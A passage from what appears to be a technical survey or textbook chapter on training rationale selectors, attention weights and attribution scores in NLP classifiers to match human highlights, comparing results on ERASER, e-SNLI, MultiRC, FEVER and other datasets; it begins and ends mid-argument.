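The predictor now learns from the selector's actual selections, including bad ones, but the label loss also affects the selector. If "horror" helps the predictor, the label loss raises the probability of keeping it while the highlight loss lowers it, and the constant $\lambda$ determines which effect is stronger. This conflict doesn't arise in a pipeline, where the label loss doesn't affect the selector. Joint training also again rewards the two models for developing a private code, which the highlight loss penalizes but doesn't rule out.

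Researchers combine the losses in different ways. DeYoung and colleagues added the highlight loss to Lei and colleagues' selector and kept its penalties on length and contiguity. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) adds a third loss based on the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Its predictor reads the whole text and its selector marks words afterwards, so the system has no hard mask. The selector and predictor can use separate language models or share one. If they share one, the highlight loss also changes the network that produces the label.

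### The like-for-like test in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' selector with and without the highlight loss on all seven datasets. This isolates the effect of supervision better than comparing different systems would. In the table, the task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets. The whole-text column gives the estimated token F1 of a selector that keeps all the text, based on the share of text that people highlighted.

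| Dataset | Token F1: labels only | Token F1: joint | Token F1: pipeline | Token F1: whole text (estimate) | Task: labels only | Task: joint | Task: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.468 | 0.03 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.708 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.134 | 0.12 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.544 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.145 | 0.32 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.860 |
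| FEVER | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.812 | 0.33 | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| MultiRC | 0.000 (failed) | 0.456 | 0.412 | 0.30 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.633 |
| CoS-E | 0.000 (failed) | 0.331 | 0.519 | 0.42 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.344 |
| e-SNLI | 0.379 | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.43 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.733 |

The clearest gain is on e-SNLI, where both versions worked and token F1 rose from 0.379 to 0.692. On MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues report that training collapsed in the version without highlights, so the rise from zero to 0.456 overstates the gain. A fairer baseline is the 0.249 that the label-only selector of Paranjape and colleagues scored on the same dataset. On FEVER and CoS-E, the supervised selector still matched the human highlights less well than selecting the whole text would have.

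On Movie Reviews, token F1 fell from 0.322 with the label-only selector to 0.285 with the supervised one. But keeping the entire review would score almost the same as the label-only selector, which may therefore have dropped very little. The supervised selector's phrases lined up with human phrases much more often, with an IOU F1 of 0.124 compared with 0.012. Its training highlights were also less complete than the test highlights, so a selector that kept only as much text as people marked in training could score at most about 0.66 on the test reviews.

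Supervision had no effect on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the two datasets with the longest texts and the smallest share of highlighted words. On such data, an unweighted loss and the length penalty both favour dropping every word. The pipeline, which sampled the unmarked sentences for training, had a token F1 of 0.468 on Evidence Inference. It also used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific articles, while the joint system used older word vectors, so the sampling may explain only part of the pipeline's result.

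The task scores barely changed, and the largest difference was 0.014, on e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that agreement with human highlights does not seem strongly correlated with predictive performance. The FEVER result is more troubling for the question of what a rationale shows, because the predictor did as well when the selector kept no highlighted words as when supervision made it keep some. The predictor may therefore be ignoring those words even when it receives them.

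On e-SNLI, the pipeline's selections matched human highlights as well as the joint system's did, but its task score was 0.733, compared with 0.917 for the joint system. Both systems selected words on this dataset, so DeYoung and colleagues' general explanation can't account for the gap. They suggest that the joint system does better because it can select any words, while the pipeline can select only sentences.

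The mismatch between training and test is a more likely cause, and e-SNLI's highlighting rules probably make it worse. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained BERT on both full texts and human highlights. The model then classified almost all e-SNLI highlights correctly, which they attributed to the highlights leaking the label. A pipeline's predictor trains on the same highlights, so it can learn to rely on whether any words in the premise are highlighted. It will then be wrong whenever the selector picks no words from a premise where annotators would have highlighted some.

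### Better evidence for the same answers

In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) looked at which selections change under supervision. Their system splits a text into sentences. BERT processes each sentence separately, together with the question and a candidate answer, and outputs one score for "true" and one for "false". The highest score overall determines the label, and the sentence that received it is the rationale.

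For label-only training, Glockner and colleagues calculate a label loss for every sentence and weight it by the sentence's confidence, with the weights normalised to sum to one. The system can reduce the total loss only by giving high scores to sentences that lead to the correct label. For highlight supervision, they add a binary cross-entropy loss on the scores, which raises the score of the correct label for highlighted sentences and lowers the scores of the others.

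On MultiRC, they grouped their best models' selections by correct and predicted label. The table gives precision, the percentage of selected sentences that belong to the human highlight.

| Correct label | Predicted label | Labels only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 79.4 | 86.5 |
| True | False | 62.3 | 78.2 |
| False | True | 45.9 | 52.4 |
| False | False | 36.2 | 80.3 |

Most of the improvement came from false answers that the system had correctly rejected. A model needs a supporting sentence to accept an answer but can reject one without finding any, so for false answers the labels give the selector little reason to prefer the sentence a person would mark. Glockner and colleagues checked this by deleting every highlighted sentence from the validation texts and running an ordinary BERT classifier on the rest. It still rejected 81.8% of the false answers but accepted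 only 28.4% of the true ones.

Supervision did not raise the system's best accuracy. Average accuracy over three runs rose from 66.8% to 69.1%, but one of the label-only runs went badly, and Glockner and colleagues credit supervision with stabilising training. In a version that could select two sentences, accuracy was 67.7% with or without highlights, the same as for BERT with the full text. Sentence-level F1 rose from 27.5 to 51.4.

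For a rejected answer, the supervised system usually displays a sentence that shares words with the question but not with the answer. This sentence is sensible evidence, and the score for "false" comes from it, but the system outputs "false" only because no other sentence got a higher score for "true". The label therefore depends on the whole text, including the sentences the user doesn't see. Training on highlights more than doubled the precision of the displayed evidence for these answers but did not remove this dependence, which also existed before supervision. Glockner and colleagues consider rationales from label-only training more trustworthy, because no second objective influences the selection.

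On film reviews, by contrast, supervision raised the same system's accuracy from 60.6% to 85.8%, compared with 90.1% for BERT with the full review. Reviews often contain both praise and criticism, so a system that classifies by its single most confident sentence can pick the wrong one. When trained without highlights, the system recognised 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. Annotators had marked only passages that supported the correct verdict, so training on the highlights taught the system which remarks to rely on. Supervision brought no such gain to Lei and colleagues' selector, which can select many passages from one review.

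### Why matching every word is a poor target

Carton and colleagues examined why highlight supervision so rarely improves accuracy. A BERT model trained on full MultiRC texts classified 68% of examples correctly when given the full text and 74% when given only the human highlights. They then randomly corrupted the highlights to see how quickly this advantage disappeared.

Removing highlighted words did far more harm than adding the same number of irrelevant ones. The highlights remained better than the full text until about 40% of their words were missing. A word-by-word loss with equal weights penalizes both errors equally. In their data, an average MultiRC example has 336 tokens, 52 of them highlighted. A selector that misses 26 highlighted tokens and one that keeps all 52 plus 26 irrelevant ones both get 92% of the tokens right. But the first has a recall of 50%, which is too low to beat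 the full text, while the second has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%.

A selector has much less room for error on FEVER and e-SNLI. Where the full-text model had an advantage, it lost it once more than about a tenth of the highlighted words were missing. On e-SNLI, added words did more harm than missing ones to a model that had also trained on highlights. This would be expected if the model relied on which parts of the premise-hypothesis pair were empty, since a single added premise word can make a neutral pair look like an entailment.

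Highlights also differ in how useful they are to a model. About 26% of the MultiRC highlights led BERT to the wrong label. Given the full text, BERT would have classified 27% of those examples correctly. A selector that reproduced these highlights would therefore give BERT lower accuracy on those examples than the full text would.

Carton and colleagues tested four changes to the standard joint training:

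1. They gave highlighted tokens a weight of 3 or 5 instead of 1, to raise recall.
2. They averaged the selector's scores within each sentence and kept or dropped whole sentences, which prevents stray omissions.
3. They replaced the mask with tags. The predictor reads every token, and a learned vector added to each one indicates whether the selector chose it.
4. They skipped the highlight loss for any text that the predictor misclassified when given the human highlight.

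They trained every combination, 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, because sentence selection makes no sense there. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Plain supervision" means joint training with a mask and none of the changes.

| Dataset | BERT, full text | Label-only selector | Plain supervision | Best variant | Best variant with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
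| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 89.9 |

Plain supervision more than doubled token F1 on MultiRC, from 22.2 to 46.5, but did not improve label accuracy. The best variant raised F1 to 57.1 and was three points more accurate than full-text BERT. Its recall was 78.4% and its precision 44.9%, so it kept most of what people highlighted, along with a lot of text they did not. The gains were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. Choosing the best of 72 models somewhat inflates the result.

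An analysis across all the models gives more reliable estimates of what each change did. Extra weight on highlighted tokens was associated with accuracy gains of 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on FEVER, and selecting whole sentences with a gain of 1.5 points on MultiRC. Skipping unhelpful highlights had no effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on e-SNLI, possibly because it left the selector with less to learn from. All three datasets pair a text with a question, claim or hypothesis. Carton and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to sentiment analysis, where highlights tend to contain redundant evidence.

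The best model on every dataset used tags, which let the predictor read the whole text and use or ignore the selector's choice. Tags therefore don't guarantee, as a hard mask does, that the predictor saw only the selected text. Carton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their results suggest that developers can avoid it, at least on MultiRC and FEVER, where the best models with a mask were within 0.2 points of the best models with tags. On MultiRC, the masked model kept about twice as much text as people had highlighted.

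On e-SNLI, the best masked model had a recall of 100% and a precision of 20.2%, which indicates that it did well by keeping practically all of the input.

### When someone adds misleading text

Supervised selectors may be harder to mislead, since a selector that has learned what evidence looks like should keep irrelevant text from reaching the predictor. Glockner and colleagues found a hint of this on a FEVER test set of 717 examples, built so that a claim's wording gives no clue to its label. Supervision raised F1 from 65.1 to 67.8, though the supervised result varied by several points between runs.

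Chen and colleagues tested the idea directly by adding a sentence to each test text without changing the correct label. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried", which resembles the claim but has no bearing on it. They tested the information-bottleneck selector with and without highlight supervision, and BERT with the full text. In SQuAD, one of their datasets, the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. SQuAD has no human highlights, so they used the sentence containing the answer as the highlight. The table gives accuracy (F1 for SQuAD) before and after the addition, averaged over sentences added at the start and at the end.

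| Dataset | BERT, full text | Label-only selector | Supervised selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

On all three datasets, the supervised selector's score fell further than the label-only selector's. Chen and colleagues emphasise this difference, which ranges from about 3 to 9 points. But the supervised selector also started higher, and the two ended with nearly the same scores. Supervision improved results on ordinary text, but one misleading sentence eliminated the improvement.

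The supervised selector kept 58.7% of the added sentences on MultiRC, compared with 35.8% for the label-only selector. On FEVER, with the sentence added at the start, the figures were about 88% and 56%. The supervised selector also nearly always kept the highlighted sentence, but it kept that sentence without the added one in only 11% of FEVER texts, compared with 32% for the label-only selector. Both selectors had to keep 40% of the sentences in every FEVER text, about twice what people highlight, so there was usually room for the added one.

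A likely explanation is that the supervised selector had learned to find sentences that resemble the claim. Highlighted sentences usually resemble it, and the added sentences were designed to. Glockner and colleagues' analysis of MultiRC is consistent with this, since the sentences their system selected as evidence for true answers shared many words with the answer. On ordinary texts, a selector that recognises evidence and one that matches words pick the same sentences, so high agreement doesn't show which kind of selector was learned.

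Attacks can also change the rationale without changing the label. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that highlight supervision did not prevent this.

Chen and colleagues' remedy was to insert two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalise the selector for keeping them. This penalised the selection of unwanted text even if the highlight loss did not. Although the inserted sentences were unrelated to the claims, training with them helped against added sentences that imitated a claim. On FEVER, the supervised selector's accuracy on the altered texts rose from 81.4% to 86.1%, and the share of texts in which it kept the highlight and left out the added sentence rose from 11% to 64%. The same training raised the label-only selector's accuracy from 82.6% to 87.0%, so it was still slightly more accurate on these texts than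 the selector trained on human highlights.

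## Supervising attention weights instead of hard masks

A developer can train a classifier's attention weights to match human highlights instead of training a hard mask. Many classifiers already compute these weights, which set each token's share in a weighted average of token vectors. The weights vary smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust them without the sampling or relaxation that hard masks need. The drawback is that a token with a low weight is still part of the input.

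### From highlight to target

Attention weights sum to one and a highlight is a list of zeros and ones, so the developer first has to rescale the highlight. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the annotator marked token $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\alpha_i$ be the model's attention weight for that token. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, use the target and loss

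$$d_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i (\alpha_i - d_i)^2$$

The target $d$ divides the attention equally among the highlighted tokens and gives none to the others. The table applies this to the horror film review, with invented attention weights.

| | A | horror | movie | that | lacks | cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
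| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attention weight | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Squared difference | 0.003 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0.123 |

The squared differences add up to 0.36, and "horror" contributes the most.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, $\sum_i d_i \ln(d_i/\alpha_i)$, which is 0.95 here. Only the highlighted tokens contribute. If the model spread its 0.60 of misplaced attention evenly over the four unmarked words, the divergence would stay the same, while the squared error would fall to about 0.28. Squared error therefore penalises concentrating attention on a single unmarked word such as "horror". Stacey and colleagues found that squared error worked better.

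### How this differs from a hard mask

When the selector and predictor are separate models, the highlight loss changes only the selector. Attention weights are part of the classifier, so supervising them changes the classifier itself. In their main design, Stacey and colleagues apply the attention loss to BERT's last layer. The loss changes how that layer calculates its attention weights, and it also changes all the layers below, which produce the token vectors that the last layer receives. It doesn't directly change the final step that predicts the label. The label loss also affects the attention weights, so the two losses can conflict, as they can when a selector and predictor are trained jointly.

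The classifier also reads the whole text, which makes a wrong highlight less harmful. Suppose careless annotators often mark neutral phrases such as "movie that" instead of "lacks cohesion". A selector that learned to do the same would remove "lacks cohesion" from the predictor's input. A classifier with supervised attention would give the phrase too little weight but could still use it.

Incomplete highlights also affect attention weights and hard masks differently. Suppose a review contains ten equally damning words and each annotator marks three of them at random. Each word is marked with probability 0.3, so a selector with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep none of them. The attention target for a word is one third when it is marked and zero otherwise, which averages 0.1. Squared error is lowest at the average, so the attention spreads evenly over all ten words. But the attention weights, like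 a selector, will still reflect any preference that annotators have for vivid words.

### Human judgments of supervised sentence weights

Zhang and colleagues' rationale-augmented convolutional network (2016) applies the idea to sentences. It turns each sentence into a vector, estimates the probability that a person would highlight it, and adds up the vectors weighted by these probabilities. The weights needn't sum to one, but otherwise they work like attention.

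Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, rebuilt this network and trained it on 1,800 film reviews with highlights. It classified 90.0% of 200 other reviews correctly. A version that learned its sentence weights from labels alone reached 88.5%, and one that simply added up the sentence vectors reached 86.0%. The gain from highlights over labels alone is three reviews, and Strout and colleagues used the best of several training runs.

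They mainly wanted to know whether the supervised weights made better explanations. They took the 166 test reviews that both weighted networks had classified correctly and showed Mechanical Turk workers two copies of each, along with the label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that a different network had weighted most heavily, and the workers chose the copy whose sentences better supported the label. They used a question with a known answer to screen out unreliable workers and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree. In a second comparison, workers chose between the label-only network's sentences and randomly chosen ones.

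| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised weights or label-only attention | 43.5% | 20.5% | 36.1% |
| Label-only attention or random sentences | 57.2% | 15.7% | 27.1% |

The workers preferred the supervised network's sentences for 72 reviews and the label-only network's for 34, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. For one negative review, the label-only network's top sentence summarised a plot about drug dealing, while the supervised network's was a complaint that the jokes fell flat. The two networks chose the same top sentence in only 18.6% of reviews, so supervision changed the explanations far more than it changed the accuracy.

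The workers judged how well the sentences supported the label, so the study measured plausibility and not whether the network relied on those sentences. On reviews that both networks misclassified, the supervised network tended to select sentences that supported its wrong label, while the label-only network selected more sentences that supported the correct one. Strout and colleagues consider this sample too small to be conclusive. If the pattern holds, a person checking a wrong label would have less reason to doubt it after reading the supervised network's explanation.

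Highlights may also be a crude target because they give every marked word the same importance. In "a truly dreadful film", each of the four words would get a target of 0.25, although "dreadful" conveys most of the sentiment. Bao and colleagues addressed this in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018). As Strout and colleagues describe it, they trained a model to convert human highlights into continuous attention weights, then applied it to new tasks with few labelled examples. On those tasks, the converted weights served as an additional training signal and improved accuracy.

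### Inside and outside the training distribution

Stacey and colleagues tested attention supervision on a much larger scale, using about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Each layer of BERT has twelve attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. The researchers supervised the heads of the last layer one at a time, ranked them by the resulting accuracy, and then tried supervising different numbers of the top-ranked heads together. They got the best results with the top three. They suggest that heads have different functions and that training all twelve to focus on the same words can interfere with those functions.

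The target for the attention weights is the average of two distributions, one from the highlighted words and one from the words in the annotator's written explanation. If the annotator highlighted only the hypothesis, as the rules required for neutral pairs, the target comes from the written explanation alone. The highlights would teach the model to ignore the premise of neutral pairs, but the explanations do not, because they can mention words from both sentences.

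The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 training runs. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target within each sentence, so that the model had to attend to arbitrary words.

| Test set | What it contains | No supervision | Supervised | Shuffled target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Pairs like those in training | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard | Pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
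| MNLI | Many kinds of written and spoken text | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS | Pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words | 56.8 | 58.4 | – |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models | 31.8 | 31.4 | – |

The gains are small but well established, except on HANS, where they are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The shuffled target lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from the words people chose and not merely from constraining the attention. On SNLI, supervision eliminated about 4% of the errors. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, it raised accuracy only from 92.6% to 92.7%.

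The improvement on unfamiliar data is notable because other uses of e-SNLI explanations had not achieved it. When Stacey and colleagues reran a pipeline of several models that generates written explanations, it gained one point on SNLI but lost 0.9 points on MNLI. They also adapted the method from *Evaluating Explanations*, which supervises the average of all the heads. The adapted method matched their own on MNLI but gained only about half as much on SNLI.

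Supervision changed the attention weights much more than it changed the accuracy. When Stacey and colleagues treated tokens with high weights as selected, token F1 against the human highlights rose from 49.8 to 69.1 for hypothesis words and from almost zero to 56.9 for premise words. Supervising all twelve heads raised the premise's share of attention in the last layer from 23% to 51%. Supervising only three heads in the last layer also raised the premise's share in the layer below, from 31% to 55%, so the loss affects more than the weights it is applied to. None of these figures shows which words the predictions depend on.

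### Why plausible attention can be unfaithful

BERT's layers mix information between words, so attention to "lacks" can include attention to "horror" that the weights don't show. DeYoung and colleagues think this mixing is probably why attention weights generally make poor explanations.

Highlight supervision could make this worse. The attention loss falls when weight moves from "horror" to "lacks", regardless of what the vector for "lacks" contains. If "horror" predicts the label, the model can lower both losses by copying information about "horror" into that vector in an earlier layer and then attending to "lacks". A reader who sees "lacks cohesion" highlighted would take it for the reason behind the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's selector similarly reads "Iran" and passes on "disappointed", except that here information about the hidden word can reach the classifier through the vectors.

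Another objection is that the weights can change a great deal without affecting the output. Stacey and colleagues also tested a design in which a linear classifier is applied to the weighted average of the token vectors. There, the score for a class is, up to a constant, a weighted average of the scores that the individual vectors would receive. If mixing has made the vectors so similar that all of them indicate a negative review, the classifier will predict a negative review whatever the weights are.

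| | A | horror | movie | that | lacks | cohesion | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the vector | −1.9 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −2.0 | |
| Weights before supervision | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −2.10 |
| Weights equal to the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.05 |

The attention loss falls from 0.36 to zero and the second set of weights looks far more sensible, but the output hardly changes and the model classifies the review as it did before. DeYoung and colleagues cite work showing that it is easy to deliberately train a model to have deceptive attention weights. The e-SNLI results are compatible with the same problem, because attention shifted a lot while accuracy changed by about a point. They don't prove it, since an unchanged average can hide many changes in individual predictions.

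ERASER compares attention with other ways of scoring words. DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier on labels alone, then ranked the words of each text separately by attention weights, gradients and LIME scores. The classifier passes BERT's token vectors through a second network that mixes them again before the attention layer. The table covers the five datasets where they used BERT. AUPRC measures agreement with human highlights. Higher values are better for both measures.

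| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | Gradients | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
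| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention matched human highlights best on three of these five datasets, although on CoS-E it barely beat a random ranking. It had the lowest comprehensiveness score of the three methods on all five, as well as on Evidence Inference and BoolQ. Removing the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence hardly more than removing random words did, except on Movie Reviews.

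The sufficiency scores are less damaging. Attention did slightly better than gradients on four of the five datasets, though LIME was best on all of them. On e-SNLI, attention was less sufficient than a random ranking.

The table shows that good agreement and low comprehensiveness can occur together even without supervision. It can't show how supervision affects faithfulness, because this attention wasn't trained on highlights.

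### What defenders of attention can reply

Strout and colleagues acknowledge the criticism but point out that attention weights offer some insight into at least one point inside the model and influence how its later parts train. The weights accurately record one step of the model's calculation, whereas LIME fits a separate model to the classifier's outputs.

One can also object that even if other weights would give the same output, this proves little about the weights a model actually uses. If two witnesses tell the same story, a judge who relied on the first could have relied on the second, but she still relied on the first. This objection works against the argument from altered weights but not against the argument from mixing, which is about what the vectors contain.

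A developer can limit the mixing by designing the model to encode each sentence separately, as Zhang and colleagues' network does. Each sentence's vector then contains nothing from the other sentences, and a sentence with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the label. This makes the network's weights easier to interpret than BERT's, but they still don't indicate which words in a sentence mattered. Strout and colleagues also showed only three of the roughly 32 sentences in a review, although the others could affect the label too.

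Finally, a developer may want attention supervision only to improve accuracy. The gains on MNLI hold whether or not the weights are faithful, but faithfulness matters if the developer displays the weights as the reason for a label.

### Penalising attribution scores

A developer who distrusts attention weights can apply the highlight loss to a different measure of importance. One common choice multiplies each input token's vector by the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector. If the model copies information about "horror" into the vector for "lacks", the class score still depends on the input word "horror", so that word's gradient score can stay high and the loss can still penalize it. This loss also updates the final classifier, which attention supervision does not directly train. But a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, so this measure can also miss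 a word that matters.

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared penalties on gradient scores with penalties on attention weights. They trained the language model BigBird on short film reviews from SST and tested it on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and the longer film reviews in Movie Reviews. They also trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI. They tried six loss functions, including the absolute difference between score and highlight and a more lenient order loss.

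The order loss requires only that every highlighted token score higher than every other token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i:\,a_i=1} \left[\min\left(\frac{r_i}{\max_{j:\,a_j=0} r_j} - 1,\; 0\right)\right]^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the importance score of token $i$. Suppose "horror" scores 0.40, the highlighted words "lacks" and "cohesion" score 0.25 and 0.15, and no other word scores above 0.40. The loss is then $(0.25/0.40 - 1)^2 + (0.15/0.40 - 1)^2 \approx 0.53$. It falls to zero once both highlighted words score higher than "horror", even if the score for "horror" stays high.

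The results below are percentages averaged over three runs, with accuracy reported for the reviews and F1 for e-SNLI and MNLI. The models were trained only on SST or e-SNLI, so the other columns measure performance on datasets not used in training.

| Penalty | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movie Reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient scores, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
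| Gradient scores, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention weights, squared error | 94.7 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 48.6 |

On SST, the penalties made almost no difference. On unfamiliar reviews, two of the reported penalties improved performance, while the order loss reduced it. On MNLI, the order loss performed best. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the best loss depends on the task. They also tested the models on examples that people had edited to change the label. On film reviews, these edits lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for the model trained without a penalty and by 1.3 points for the model trained with the absolute-difference penalty on gradient scores.

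Some of these gains are less certain than they look. Without a penalty, the Movie Reviews results had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, larger than the gain itself. The MNLI gains start from a very weak model. Stacey and colleagues' unsupervised BERT classified 72.4% of MNLI pairs correctly, and supervision added less than a point.

It is also doubtful that closer agreement with people caused the gains. When Joshi and colleagues trained on SST with the settings they chose for their main experiments, the absolute-difference loss fell by only 1.3%, so the importance scores can hardly have moved closer to the highlights. The order loss fell by 48% but led to the worst results on unfamiliar reviews. Percentages for different losses aren't strictly comparable, but 1.3% is a small fall for any loss. Joshi and colleagues warn that better accuracy without a falling highlight loss is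 likely due to lucky runs.

Another experiment replaced the human highlights with a general list of sentiment words, treating every listed word in a review as highlighted. With the absolute-difference loss, accuracy was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on Movie Reviews, slightly better than with human highlights in the same experiment. Models trained with the word list did worse on edited examples and on tests of specific skills such as handling negation. For ordinary reviews, though, much of the benefit may come from showing the model which words express sentiment, which does not require highlighting individual texts.

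### Mixing predicted highlights into attention

Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, combine a selector with attention in a system called CHARM. It detects moral language in short texts, such as appeals to loyalty or accusations of cheating, and is built on Llama 3.1 8B. A selector learns from the highlights in MFTCXplain to estimate the probability that a person would mark each token. CHARM normalises these probabilities and mixes them with the language model's own attention weights:

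$$\alpha_i = (1-\rho)\,\alpha_i^{\text{model}} + \rho\,\alpha_i^{\text{selector}}$$

During training, the system learns the mixing share $\rho$, which lies between zero and one. In the horror film example, suppose the selector assigns 0.5 each to "lacks" and "cohesion", and $\rho$ is 0.6. The weight of "horror" then falls from 0.40 to 0.16, while "lacks" rises to 0.40 and "cohesion" to 0.36. Unlike a hard mask, the mixture leaves "horror" with some weight unless $\rho$ reaches one or the model's own attention gives the word zero weight.

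Fu and Rizoiu compared the full system with a version trained without highlights. The table gives the results on MFTCXplain, where the task is to detect ten moral categories.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with human highlights | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| AUPRC | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
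| Label F1 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Label AUC | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Highlights helped classification only a little. The largest rise in label F1 on other datasets was 0.07, on a set of only 132 texts. AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, never rose by more than 0.01. Fu and Rizoiu don't report how much the results varied between runs for this comparison.

The improvement in both faithfulness scores suggests that supervised steering can make a rationale more faithful as well as more plausible, but the two versions select different words, and each score depends on the version's own selection. The version without highlights may have relied on the human-highlighted words just as much and simply failed to select them. Testing this would require removing the same words from the input of both versions. Fu and Rizoiu also measured the fall in the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted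 label, so for misclassified texts the scores do not describe the system's decision.

### Attention or a hard mask?

None of these experiments cleanly compares supervised attention with a supervised hard mask on the same data. ERASER evaluates its hard selectors and soft scores with different measures. Carton and colleagues' comparison comes closest, but it compares masks with tags rather than with attention weights.

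A second system tested on e-SNLI, by some of the same researchers, allows a rough comparison. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2022) splits each hypothesis into phrases. BERT reads the premise with one phrase or a short run of phrases at a time, with the rest of the hypothesis masked. The system then decides whether that part contradicts the premise or adds something the premise doesn't imply. It labels the pair a contradiction if any part contradicts the premise, neutral if none does but some part adds something, and entailment otherwise. For example, if the hypothesis says that a man in a wetsuit "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard" and the premise mentions no surfboard, the last phrase alone makes the pair neutral.

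This design shows for certain which parts of the hypothesis determined the label, though it doesn't explain the decision about each part. It classified 90.3% of SNLI pairs correctly without highlights and 90.5% with them, compared with 90.8% for ordinary BERT. Highlights raised the accuracy of the decisions about individual parts from 84.8% to 88.3%. Randomly hiding the longer runs of phrases during training raised it to 87.9% without any highlights.

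Supervised attention gained 0.4 points on the same test set and the phrase-based system gained 0.2, but ordinary BERT scored 89.8% in the attention experiments and 90.8% in the phrase-based ones. This one-point difference is larger than either gain, so the results can't show which approach makes better use of highlights. They suggest, however, that a system that makes hard decisions about phrases can stay within half a point of ordinary BERT on this task.

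## Learning from a small number of highlighted examples

Most of the supervised systems described so far used human highlights for every training text. Outside a benchmark, a developer is more likely to have class labels for every text but highlights for only a few. For example, a hospital may have years of clinical notes labeled with a diagnosis, but a doctor may only have time to mark the evidence in a hundred of them.

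Pruthi and colleagues formalise this case as $n$ labelled texts, $m$ of which also have highlights, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. How much a system can learn from the other $n - m$ texts depends on whether it picks the evidence before or after it predicts the label.

### Evidence first or label first

Let $x$ be a text, $y$ its label and $e$ its highlight. A system that extracts evidence and then classifies splits the joint probability of label and highlight like this:

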